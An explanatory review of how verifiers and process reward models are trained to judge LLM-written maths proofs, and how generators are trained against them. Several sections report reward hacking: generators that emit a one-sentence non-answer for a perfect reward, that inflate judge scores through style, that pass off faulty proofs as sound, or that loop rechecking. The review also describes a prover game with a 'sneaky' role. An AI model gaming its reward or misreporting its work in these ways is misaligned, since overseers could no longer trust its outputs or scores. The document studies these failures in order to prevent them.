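Analyzing a proof several times helps because a verifier that usually misses an error may catch it sometimes. Suppose each analysis has a 30% chance of catching a particular fatal error, and the meta-verifier is always right. With eight analyses, the chance that at least two catch the error is about 74%, and the proof then gets the correct label. The chance that exactly one catches it is about 20%, in which case an expert labels the proof or it is discarded. In the other 6% of cases, all eight miss the error and the faulty proof gets a label of 1.

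This calculation assumes that the analyses fail independently, but they all come from the same model. If the verifier hasn't learned to recognise a certain kind of error, all eight analyses will probably miss it, and raising n won't help much. The next verifier will then train on the faulty proof as an example of a good one.

In the last two rounds of training, the automatic procedure completely replaced expert marking. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but don't give a rate of agreement. They still needed people to write the marking scheme, score the first set of proofs and grade the analyses that trained the meta-verifier. Experts also still need to check proofs labelled 1, because the procedure can't detect an error that every analysis misses.

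### Other sources of labels

Existing models can also do the marking. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier* (first called Proof-RM), assembled 20,904 marked proofs with less than 100 hours of human checking, and estimate that marking them all by hand would have taken at least 1,200. Some of the proofs are official competition solutions, which they counted as correct. To get a wide range of errors, they had four models write new proofs, reword official ones, or fill in key steps that the researchers had removed. The errors in the filled-in proofs were harder to notice and more like human mistakes.

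Three models then judged each new proof, one of them three times, and the researchers kept a proof only if all five judgements agreed. People then checked samples from each combination of problem source, writing method and model. The researchers discarded a combination if the models' verdicts matched people's too rarely, raising the required agreement rate from 75% to 90% over three rounds. Of the 30 combinations checked, 18 passed, with average agreement of 94.3%, so roughly one label in 18 may be wrong.

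Requiring unanimity makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes the proofs that are hard for models to judge, which are probably the most useful ones to learn from. Kong and colleagues instead looked for proofs on which repeated automatic checks disagreed, and gave those to experts with doctoral-level training. The experts annotated only about 2,000 proofs, but they read each one to the end, explained what was wrong, and separated fatal errors from minor ones.

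The Chinese company MiniMax had no verifier good enough to start a cycle like DeepSeek's, so it used leading outside models. MiniMax's *MaxProof* reports that several of these models scored each proof while a generator was being trained, and that the lowest score counted. MiniMax later trained its own verifier on the models' verdicts and lists of errors. Taking the lowest score lets fewer faulty proofs through but rejects sound proofs more often, and a verifier trained on these verdicts is likely to be just as strict.

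A formal proof checker can supply labels too. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write each step of a proof in both ordinary language and the language of the proof checker Lean. The models didn't see whether Lean accepted their steps, so they couldn't correct their mistakes. When Lean rejected a step, the researchers labelled that step and everything after it as wrong. The dataset has 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps, and needed no human annotation.

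Lean is exact, but it rejects correct mathematics when the code has a technical fault. The researchers used a model to filter out such cases, then had Claude Opus 5 judge some of the proofs without seeing their labels. It judged only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct to be wrong, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. The researchers then removed the kinds of failure that were mostly technical. In the two most common kinds they kept, however, Claude had judged 26 of 60 rejected steps to be sound.

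A verifier can apparently learn a lot from labels this noisy. After training on them, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 72.8% on Hard2Verify, a score that averages its accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions. The model scored 37.1% before training, and 63.1% when trained instead on an older set of human labels. On another benchmark, the human labels gave the better result, 83.0 against 74.9.

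### Rewarding the reasons

Yang and colleagues rewarded their verifier only for reaching the right verdict. Because a guess is right half the time, training reinforced some poor checking. At first the verifier tended to accept proofs, and its acceptances were much shorter than its rejections, which had to explain an error. Standard GRPO gives each response about the same total weight, so each token in a short response has more effect on training. Training therefore favoured brief approvals with little checking. Giving every token equal weight made the analyses long and repetitive instead, so the researchers used a mixture of the two weightings.

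They also had another model look for repetition, loops and abrupt conclusions, and withheld the reward when it found any. This model doesn't check the mathematics, so a fluent analysis with an invented fault still passes. With these changes, the largest verifier's accuracy on the team's own test proofs rose from 72.5% to 82.4%.

MiniMax decided against rewarding the verdict alone, arguing that a verifier could learn to sort proofs by surface patterns without really reading them. Its reward depends mostly on whether the verifier names the right errors:

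reward = 0.7 × match with the known errors + 0.3 × match with the known verdict

Kong and colleagues had a separate model compare each of the verifier's analyses with the experts' notes. The reward is 1 for a full match, 0.75 for a good but imperfect one, 0.5 for the right verdict with poor reasons, and 0 for the wrong verdict. This comparison is easier than the task of DeepSeek's meta-verifier, because the notes identify the real errors. The comparing model agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time. But the method needs expert notes for every training proof, whereas DeepSeek's meta-verifier can grade an analysis of a proof that no expert has read.

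The rewards differ most when a verifier rejects a faulty proof for an invented reason. Yang and colleagues give this a reward of 1, Kong and colleagues give 0.5, MiniMax gives 0.3, and DeepSeek gives 0 if the meta-verifier detects the invented reason. On hard proofs, partial credit can reinforce an invented reason as strongly as a real one. Suppose one of four analyses rejects a faulty proof for an invented reason and the other three accept it. Under Kong and colleagues' scheme, the rewards are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO divides by the rewards' standard deviation, so the rejection gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had found the real error. With DeepSeek's reward, all four analyses would get 0 if the meta-verifier detected the invented reason, and the proof would have no effect on training. But partial credit does at least teach a weak verifier that the proof is bad.

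Kong and colleagues trained the same model with and without rewarding its reasons, then tested it on 94 new proofs. It rejected 51.6% of the faulty proofs before training, 67.3% after training on verdicts alone, and 72.1% after training on reasons as well. Because the test was so small, the difference between the two trained versions amounts to only a few proofs. Both versions also accepted fewer valid proofs, about 66% compared with 76.1% before training.

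The mix of training proofs made a bigger difference than rewarding reasons. Adding more of the hard, expert-marked proofs raised the share of faulty proofs rejected to 79.8%, but the share of valid proofs accepted fell to 56.8%, because most of the added proofs were faulty. The researchers then had models repair faulty proofs by following the experts' corrections, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs that strong models had approved. With these, the verifier accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and rejected 77.0% of faulty ones. Adding the repaired proofs raised the verifier's score on a combined measure of the two rates from 66.4 to 79.1, while rewarding reasons had raised it from 66.4 to 69.0.

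A verifier can learn from written explanations even if it outputs only a score. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics*, trained a verifier called Math-Minos on 30,000 written critiques, then on ordinary labels of right and wrong. The finished verifier is fast because it doesn't write a critique before giving its score. GPT-4 wrote the training critiques. By itself, it judged only 59.7% of steps correctly on competition problems, so the researchers told it which steps were right and wrong and asked it only to explain why.

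Of 600 solutions from the training data that reached the right answer through a faulty step, a verifier trained without critiques recognised 74% as faulty, and Math-Minos recognised 92%. Using Math-Minos as the judge when training a generator raised the generator's accuracy on GSM8K to 83.6%, compared with 81.8% for the ordinary verifier. The quality of the critiques mattered. When GPT-4 wrote them without knowing which steps were right, they brought no clear benefit, and when a 7-billion-parameter model wrote them, the verifier did slightly worse than with no critiques.

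## Should each step be judged, or the whole solution?

The verifiers that DeepSeek and MiniMax trained give a whole proof one score. A *process reward model* is a verifier that scores each step of a solution separately. Scoring each step should show where the error is and help with *credit assignment*, which means working out which parts of a solution deserve reward or blame.

Suppose a generator tries to prove in three steps that there are infinitely many primes. It lists some primes, multiplies them together and adds 1, then declares the result a new prime. Only the third step is false. If a verifier gives the whole proof a score of 0 and other attempts in the group do better, GRPO gives every token the same negative advantage. Training then discourages the multiplication, the best idea in the proof, as strongly as the false claim. Scoring each step separately could let training discourage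 only the false claim.

Right and wrong steps often appear in the same solution. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, sampled 1,000 solutions from a model with 8 billion parameters and judged every step. They found that 18.2% of the steps in solutions with the right answer were wrong, while 49.9% of the steps in solutions with the wrong answer were right.

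### Human labels for every step

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They used a 70-billion-parameter model and the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K. Annotators marked the first major mistake, if there was one, in each of 1,560 solutions. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which produced 9,856 labelled steps. The researchers trained one verifier with these labels and another with the answer key.

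To train the generator with step scores, the researchers had it write 96 candidates for each step, kept the one the verifier scored highest, and continued from there. With the verifier that scored whole solutions, they had the generator write 96 complete solutions and kept the one with the highest score. In both cases, they then trained the generator on the solutions they had kept.

Step labels and answer-key labels gave almost the same results. When the verifier also chose the final solution from 96 candidates, the answer was wrong on 12.9% of problems with step labels and 12.7% with answer-key labels. Among solutions with right answers, 3.8% contained a faulty step with step labels and 3.4% with answer-key labels, a difference much smaller than the disagreement between annotators. Rewarding the generator directly for matching the answer key did worse. In two runs that used only five human-written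 example solutions, 12.4% of the generator's solutions with right answers contained a faulty step under this direct reward, compared with 5.5% when it trained on a verifier's scores.

That verifier was trained only on answer-key labels, yet its judgements agreed more with the annotators' step labels than with the answer-key labels. Perhaps this is because the easiest way to predict whether the answer to a simple arithmetic problem is right is to check the arithmetic.

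OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) then used harder problems and far more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral, in 75,000 solutions to competition problems from a dataset called MATH. They stopped at the first mistake in each solution. They mostly saw solutions that the current verifier rated highly but that had the wrong answer, because the verifier must have missed a mistake in those. Tests with smaller models suggested that choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

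The researchers ranked solutions by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. A ten-step solution with nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.3 scores about 0.27, so one doubtful step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. Choosing the top-ranked solution gave the right answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from newer mathematics and science exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the process reward model's choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a verifier trained on answer-key labels and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

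These two verifiers had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a fairer test on small models, using the large process reward model to supply both kinds of label for the same solutions. The verifiers trained on step labels still did better. The researchers' explanation is that step labels make credit assignment easier, meaning that they help identify where a solution went wrong. On hard problems most solutions contain an error somewhere, so a verifier learns little from one more solution labeled wrong. They think DeepMind found no difference because it had too few step labels.

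However, OpenAI tested only how well the verifier chose among finished solutions. It deliberately left out generator training, during which the generator can learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

### Labels from a model's own continuations

Collecting hundreds of thousands of human labels is expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labellers with a model and an answer key. It defined a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer.

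Suppose a solution has reached its fourth step. A second model, the *completer*, finishes the solution from there eight times, and a program compares each final answer with the known correct answer. If three of the eight match, the step's *soft* label is 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375. Its *hard* label is 1 because at least one answer matched, and would be 0 if none had.

The team labelled about 440,000 solutions this way and trained on the hard labels, which were more convenient and worked about as well. With four continuations per step, the hard labels matched the researchers' hand labels on 86% of 160 GSM8K steps. Accuracy fell with more continuations, apparently because at least one was then more likely to reach the right answer despite a bad step.

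*Math-Shepherd* did train a generator, with a reward after every step. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training with a learned verifier that gave one reward at the end raised the scores to 81.8% and 31.3%, so rewarding each step added about two points. After the step-by-step training, though, the process reward model was worse than a majority vote at choosing among the generator's MATH solutions. *Math-Shepherd* suggests this may be because the reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the improved generator.

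### Promise is not validity

A label based on continuations measures the chance of reaching the right answer from a step, not whether the step is valid. When a pupil simplifies 16/64 by striking out the 6s, every continuation will reach the right answer, 1/4, so this invalid step gets the highest possible label. A valid step that sets up a long calculation gets 0 if the model completing the solution gets the calculation wrong in all eight continuations.

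Alibaba's Qwen team encountered this problem when it built its own process reward models. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on three kinds of step labels. They tested how well each version found the first error in a solution, using a score that combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors. They also had each version pick one of eight solutions and counted how often the chosen solution's final answer was right.

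| Source of the step labels | Training samples | Finding the first error | Right answer when picking from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A model judging each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The version trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, despite having the fewest labels, but the order is reversed in the last column. The differences there are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers beat all three versions, at 66.2%. The reversal still makes sense, because a verifier that rejects a right answer for its faulty reasoning scores lower on a test that only checks answers. On solutions with right answers but faulty reasoning, the version trained on human labels found the error 38.2% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a version trained on the public *Math-Shepherd* data.

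The team also examined where several public process reward models gave their lowest scores. In some models, more than 40% of the lowest scores fell on the last step, which usually contains the answer. These models had come close to checking only the answer.

Zhang and colleagues got better results by keeping only the solutions where the continuations and a model judge gave the same location for the error, which left about 40% of the data. They then applied the same filter to a larger collection and trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier that scored 73.5 at finding errors and a 72-billion-parameter one that scored 78.3. But o1-mini, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 87.9 when the team just asked it to check the solutions.

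Continuations can't be used to label the steps of a proof if there is no final answer to compare the continuations with. *ScalePRM* (2025) aims to remove this limit by using more computation for checking, so that it needs neither human labels nor known answers.

### Why adding up the scores fails

Reinforcement learning normally credits each action with the sum of the rewards that follow it. If every acceptable step receives 0.9, a three-step solution receives 2.7, while the same solution padded to ten steps receives 9. The generator can therefore raise its reward by adding more steps that contain no errors.

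In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) blame this sum for many of the failures in training with step scores. In one example, the process reward model gave high scores to opening remarks about how to approach the problem and negative scores to the faulty calculations that followed. Summing the scores made the remarks more likely and the calculations less likely, so the generator learned to discuss problems without solving them.

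Their method, PURE, treats a solution as only as good as its worst step. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get 0. In practice PURE uses a softer version, which gives lower scores more weight and then adds them up as usual. Suppose a solution has four steps, and the third contains an error:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
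|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the process reward model | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| Credit with a sum | 1.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Credit with a strict minimum | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Credit with PURE's softer version | −0.30 | −0.39 | −0.48 | 0.08 |

The algorithm then subtracts a baseline, as GRPO does. Using the sum gives a failed solution positive credit for its opening. The strict minimum prevents this and removes the reward for padding, but it penalizes the two sound steps as much as the faulty one, which loses much of the precision that scoring steps was meant to provide. The softer minimum at least puts the largest penalty on the error.

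In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training on the sum of step rewards collapsed almost immediately. PURE, which uses the minimum instead, matched answer-key training in about 30% as many updates. Their best model combined PURE with answer-key rewards on a tenth of the problems and averaged 53.3% on five benchmarks. Even with PURE, they had to guard against the generator writing solutions with one step or none.

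### High scores and wrong answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) later trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME. The reward came entirely from a process reward model, with no answer key to restrain the generator. They ran the experiment twice, using a different public model as the judge each time.

The first judge was one of the Qwen team's own process reward models, and the reward was the lowest score it gave to any step. Within 100 updates, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The generator had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mistake, so its lowest score is high. Using the lowest score removes the incentive to pad a solution, but it can give a perfect reward to a response that solves nothing.

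The other judge, a Skywork model, estimates the chance of eventual success, so the researchers used its score for the last step as the reward. The reward climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never got above 3–4%. To find out what the judge was rewarding, they had the generator solve problems from the 2025 AIME, then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. So 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395) came from style.

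The other 57% remained after the rewording, but it wasn't better reasoning, because nearly all the answers were still wrong. Tiwari and colleagues describe these solutions as elaborate but flawed.

A model this small can hardly solve any AIME problems, so it had few correct attempts to learn from and was more likely to learn shortcuts. The experiment shows that a verifier can do well on tests of error-finding, as the Qwen model did, and still be a terrible reward when used alone. It doesn't show that step scores always fail, and *Math-Shepherd*'s gains on easier problems suggest that they don't.

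### Step scores in a supporting role

More recent methods keep the answer key and use step scores to supplement it. Xie and colleagues do this with rubrics. GPT-5 solves each problem several times, an answer key sorts the attempts into right and wrong, and GPT-5 then writes a rubric based on the differences between them. During training, a judge model matches each rubric item to a step. Each token's advantage has two parts:

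advantage = the usual advantage from the answer key + the step's rubric score relative to the same-numbered step in other attempts

This method raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 3.57 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 2.75 points for a 32-billion-parameter one, compared with *Rubrics as Rewards*, which gives the whole answer one rubric score. On the 2025 AIME, the share of solutions with a right answer and no faulty steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%. *Rubrics as Rewards* had also taught the generator to keep rechecking its work, often without finishing, because the rubric rewarded visible effort. This looping fell from 48.1% of solutions to 26.5%.

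The researchers say that separating the two parts removes the incentive to game the rubric. That claim seems too strong, since a higher rubric score still raises the advantage, and a quarter of the solutions still looped. Comparing steps by number is also crude, because the third step of one solution may be unrelated to the third step of another.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores only when every attempt in a group has the wrong answer. If even one attempt succeeds, the reward depends only on the answer key. Without step scores, GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Such groups are common. Before training, the study's 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH problems.

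When all the attempts fail, VeriGate takes each step, adds up the scores from that step to the end, and compares the total with the group's average. This cancels any inflation that affects all the attempts equally. It doesn't fully remove the problem that PURE was meant to solve, because an attempt with more steps than the others can still get larger totals.

The reported gains of about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one are averages of relative gains on six benchmarks. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively. Most of the 12% comes from the larger model solving three AIME problems instead of two.

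Agrawal and colleagues also tried multiplying the step scores into one reward for the whole solution, again only when every attempt had failed. For the smaller model, this alone produced about two points of the three-point gain. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having some reward when the answer key gives none, and less from assigning that reward to particular steps. A variant of GRPO with no step scores gained 1.8 points. When the multiplied scores replaced the answer key on every problem, the smaller model got only 31% on GSM8K, compared with 71% for ordinary GRPO. The larger model's score dropped almost not at all, and it isn't clear why.

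### What the proof systems do

DeepSeek-R1's developers trained it without step rewards. Cheng and colleagues point out that the developers list process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts. In their survey, Liu and colleagues conclude that step scores often help to choose among solutions or guide a search, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects to step rewards on principle, arguing that models can game a learned judge of steps, a problem that answer keys had removed.

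Proofs usually have no answer key, but the published systems still don't reward individual steps. DeepSeekMath-V2 and MiniMax's MaxProof both train the generator with a score for the whole proof, while the verifier's critique shows where the error is.

A whole-proof score can account for omissions. If a proof by cases leaves out a case, every step in it may be valid, so a verifier that looks only for bad steps may miss the omission. Step labels may still be useful for training the verifier. LeanPRM gets them from a formal proof checker, which tests whether each step is valid, so the labels don't confuse validity with promise.

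## How is a model trained to write proofs that pass the check, and how well does it work?

The simplest reward for a proof generator is a trained verifier's score, and Shao and colleagues started with that. They then added a second part to the reward because the generator was poor at judging its own proofs. It could improve a proof when the verifier pointed out the flaws, but when asked to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to label the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

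This is a serious weakness on hard problems, where first attempts usually fail, because a generator that passes its own faulty proof stops working on it too early.

### A reward for honest self-assessment

In the final version, the generator writes a proof, then a critique of the proof and a score, using the verifier's marking scheme. If the response is in the required format, then

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

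The proof score comes from the verifier. The self-assessment score follows the same formula as the verifier's own training reward, with the verifier's score in place of the expert's. If the critique gets full marks whenever the generator's score is right, the main cases work out like this:

| Proof and self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|
| Sound proof, rated sound | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00 |
| Proof with a minor flaw, rated 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
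| Worthless proof, admitted to be worthless | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| Worthless proof, claimed to be sound | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The generator therefore earns more for admitting a failure than for hiding it, but much less than for succeeding. Even a sound proof that the generator wrongly rates as worthless earns 0.76. A generator that finds a minor flaw in its draft earns 0.62 for reporting it and 1.00 for fixing it, so the reward also encourages it to look for flaws before it finishes.

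The self-assessment matters most when every proof in a group fails. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem, all worthless, and admits this in only one of them. If the reward used only the proof scores, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem. With the self-assessment included, the rewards are 0.24, 0, 0 and 0. The attempt with the accurate self-assessment gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had contained the only sound proof in the group. That advantage applies to every token in the response, so training reinforces the worthless proof along with the self-assessment.

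If one of the other three attempts is sound and rated sound, the rewards become 1, 0.24, 0 and 0. The sound proof's advantage is about +1.68, the honest failure's is −0.17, and each false claim's is −0.76. Training now discourages the honest failure slightly and the false claims much more strongly.

Shao and colleagues also put the marking scheme in the generator's prompt. They told the generator that it could leave problems unresolved if it reported them, and that the worst response was a wrong solution presented as correct. They added, "If you cheat, we will know." They wanted the generator to raise its reward by reasoning about what a marker would object to, and to rely less on trial and error.

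### The cycle between generator and verifier

As the generator improves, its errors become subtler. The automatic labelling described earlier turns these errors into new training examples for the verifier. The improved verifier then scores the generator's proofs in the next round of training.

In each round, the researchers train the verifier first and use it as the starting point for the generator, so the generator starts with some skill at checking proofs. From the second round on, the verifier starts from a model that combines the previous round's skills in writing and checking proofs. At the end, a single model can do both.

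The cycle is meant to keep the verifier ahead of the generator, but the two may have the same blind spots because they share an origin. Shao and colleagues don't report results for each round or for a generator trained without the self-assessment reward, so it isn't clear how much the cycle or the reward contributed.

### A small generator with a small judge

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tried to train a proof generator with only 4 billion parameters, compared with DeepSeekMath-V2's 685 billion. They first trained it to imitate DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs of about 4,300 olympiad problems. This improved its proofs but also made it ramble. It often wrote hundreds of thousands of tokens, especially when its attempt was failing, even though the proofs it learned from were at most 45,000 tokens long. The researchers think it was copying the surface form of long proofs.

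They then used GRPO with 16 attempts per problem. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had written a 7-point rubric for each problem. One rubric gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it is periodic. It also lists claims that earn no points. During training, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model, marked each proof against the problem's rubric.

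To choose this judge, the researchers measured how far each candidate scored a proof above or below the average for its problem, and compared that with Gemini 3 Pro's marks. They used relative scores because GRPO subtracts the group's average, so a judge that gives every proof one point too many does no harm. The 20-billion-parameter judge was off by 1.19 points on average, and a 120-billion-parameter one by 1.16. They used the smaller judge because it was faster and cheaper. Showing it a reference solution as well as the rubric made it slightly worse.

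An average error of more than one point out of seven is large, but the training still worked to some extent. On ProofBench, one of the two proof benchmarks used, the finished generator scored 44.9%, while its judge scored 38.4% when writing proofs itself. A generator can apparently outperform its judge when the judge has a good marking scheme. However, this generator had also learned from DeepSeekMath-V2, a much stronger model.

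The last part of the training prepares the generator to work in stages. The generator writes part of its reasoning, a second model summarises the progress, and the generator continues from the summary. This lets it reason for much longer than it could in a single response.

### Several judges, and the lowest score

MiniMax trained its M3 model with three judges after an earlier run with a single judge ended in reward hacking. Two of the judges use a rubric, and the third looks for errors without one. The lowest of the three scores becomes the reward.

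Before a proof reaches the judges, simple rules give a score of zero to empty, repetitive or overlong responses. Another model then removes stock openings, step headings and sections labelled "verification", so that the generator gains less from learning a format the judges score higher. MiniMax says all this checking noticeably slowed training.

MiniMax also discards groups in which the scores are nearly equal. Suppose three proofs score 5 out of 7 and a fourth scores 5.1. The difference is probably noise, but after division by the standard deviation, the fourth proof's advantage is again +1.73. Without the filter, training would reinforce that proof as strongly as a sound proof among three failures.

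M3 gets no reward for assessing its own proofs. MiniMax trained one version of the model to write proofs, one to find errors and one to repair faulty proofs, then merged the three into the released model.

### NVIDIA's version

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA trained its 550-billion-parameter model Nemotron 3 Ultra for the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). NVIDIA made two specialist versions. One learned by imitating 414,890 examples that a DeepSeek model had written. More than half of the examples were assessments of proofs, and the rest included proofs, revisions and checks of other assessments.

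The researchers trained the other specialist with reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems. The starting model had solved each of these in one, two or three out of four attempts, so a group of attempts at the same problem was likely to contain both successes and failures. The researchers largely followed DeepSeek's reward design, but gave the proof score a weight of 1 and the self-assessment a weight of 0. They don't explain why, but perhaps they saw less need for self-assessment because their system sends every proof to a panel of judges anyway.

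Unlike DeepSeek, they didn't turn the two specialists into a single model. The competition system used both of them together with the original model.

### Results, and who marked them

All the best results depend on a search run after training, while the model works on the test problem. DeepSeek's version starts with 64 proofs and analyses each one 64 times, making 4,096 analyses before any revision. It takes the 64 best proofs and pairs each with eight analyses, preferring those that found faults. The generator then writes a new proof from each proof-analysis pair. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

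With this search, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates where the best human score was 90. DeepSeek's experts marked these solutions, as well as the model's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems from Google DeepMind. The model did better than DeepMind's gold-medal system on the easier half of that set and was competitive with it on the harder half.

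Shao and colleagues also report that their generator beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems with one attempt and no revision. But their own verifier graded the proofs, and they had trained the generator to raise that verifier's scores, so this is weaker evidence.

| System | Test | Score | Who marked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2, with search | IMO 2025 | 35/42 | DeepSeek's experts |
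| DeepSeekMath-V2, with search | Putnam 2024 | 118/120 | DeepSeek's experts |
| QED-Nano, with search | IMO-ProofBench | 56.9% | Gemini 3 Pro |
| MiniMax-M3, without search | IMO-ProofBench | 67.4% | GPT-5.4 |
| MiniMax-M3, with search | IMO 2025 | 35/42 | MiniMax, with an expert review |
| Nemotron, with search | IMO 2026 | 30/42 | Official IMO graders |

The two IMO-ProofBench scores come from different judges, so they aren't directly comparable. Qu and colleagues had an experienced evaluator check a sample of QED-Nano's proofs. The evaluator's grades matched Gemini's on most of them, though Gemini's were sometimes slightly higher. The grades differed sharply on one algebra-heavy proof, in which the evaluator found an error and too many gaps. MiniMax's expert review confirmed that every contest proof with full marks was complete and correct.

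Nemotron's score is the best evidence of the six, because the IMO's own graders marked its proofs and the problems were new. It scored 30, one point above the gold-medal cutoff, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Its own verifiers had estimated a total of about 32, and a jury of three outside models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, later gave about the same total. Both estimates were too high on the same two problems, which the researchers attribute to a blind spot that model judges share. Without official grading, the published score would probably have been higher.

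Other AI systems scored higher than 30 points that year. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (also known as RedNote), announced perfect scores. Xiaohongshu described its score as the first perfect one by a language model under the IMO's official judging process.

### Gains from training and gains from search

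QED-Nano's results partly separate what the generator learned in training from what search added:

| | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| After imitating DeepSeekMath-V2 | 39.5% | 33.3% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 40.0% | 44.9% |
| With search | 56.9% | 62.6% |

On IMO-ProofBench, imitation added about 19 points and search about 17. Reinforcement learning with the AI judge added half a point, which is less than the variation between runs. On ProofBench, it added nearly 12 points, but search still added more. The search used about 2 million tokens per problem, 22 times as many as a single attempt. DeepSeek's search method reached 54.0% on IMO-ProofBench with 1.6 million tokens per problem.

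These figures may understate the value of reinforcement learning. It shortened the rambling responses that imitation produced, and training in stages made the generator better at using later rounds of work. Qu and colleagues don't report how the imitation-only model performs with the full search, so some of the gain in the last row may also depend on reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's search method is useful mainly for proofs. When Qu and colleagues used it on problems with final answers, QED-Nano's accuracy fell from 66.3% to 58.3%. The method rejects solutions that skip details, including many with the right answer, and the solutions that replace them look more rigorous but are wrong more often. The effect depends on the model, since the same method helped GPT-OSS-20B on these problems.

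Moshkov and colleagues compared their three versions of Nemotron on 30 problems worth 7 points each, for a maximum of 210. Each version wrote, checked and revised its own proofs for up to eight rounds, and the jury of three outside models gave the scores. The first two rows below count only problems where the version had accepted one of its own proofs. The last row also counts the version's best remaining proof for each of the other problems.

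| | Original model | Trained by imitation | Trained by reinforcement | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one round | 34 | 70 | 47 | 91 |
| After eight rounds | 145 | 147 | 152 | 167 |
| Including proofs not accepted | 162 | 165 | 180 | 188 |

Imitation doubled the score after one round, but after the full search, with its repeated attempts and revisions, the original model was only three points behind. Reinforcement learning gave a more lasting gain of 18 points, mostly on problems where the search had failed. The search ended with accepted proofs for 23 problems with either model, but on the remaining seven, the reinforcement-trained model's best attempts earned 28 points and the original's earned 17.

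Training also helped by producing a model that succeeds on different problems. In a separate test of the first round, the best proofs from the reinforcement-trained version's 128 attempts per problem scored 135. Doubling the number of attempts raised this only to 139. Adding 64 attempts by the imitation-trained version instead, which took about the same number of tokens, raised it to 159. So we can't simply add the benefits of training and search, because a larger search gains little from more attempts by the same model.

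MiniMax reports only how much search contributed. Its method, MaxProof, starts with 32 proofs and revises four of the best in each round. For each, the model writes one version that repairs the reported errors and another that tries a different approach. MaxProof raised M3's score from 27 to 35 on the 2025 IMO and from 26 to 36 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

Two of the contest problems show how search can fail. On the last problem of the 2025 IMO, no proof earned any points in ten rounds of revision, apparently because the model never found a workable idea. On a problem from the American contest, the search found a proof worth 6 out of 7, but MaxProof submitted one worth 2. The model chooses the final proof by comparing candidates in pairs, and it preferred the style of the worse one.

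### Proofs that a weaker reader can check

Before these systems, OpenAI researchers had studied training against a verifier for a different purpose, to keep solutions readable. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a generator on school arithmetic using only an answer key. The generator became accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct became slower and less accurate as the generator's training went on.

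The alternative was a game between a large generator and a much smaller verifier. Depending on its instructions, the generator tries to convince the verifier with either a correct solution (the helpful role) or an incorrect one (the sneaky role). In each round, the researchers first train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using an answer key and examples from earlier rounds. They then train the generator against that verifier.

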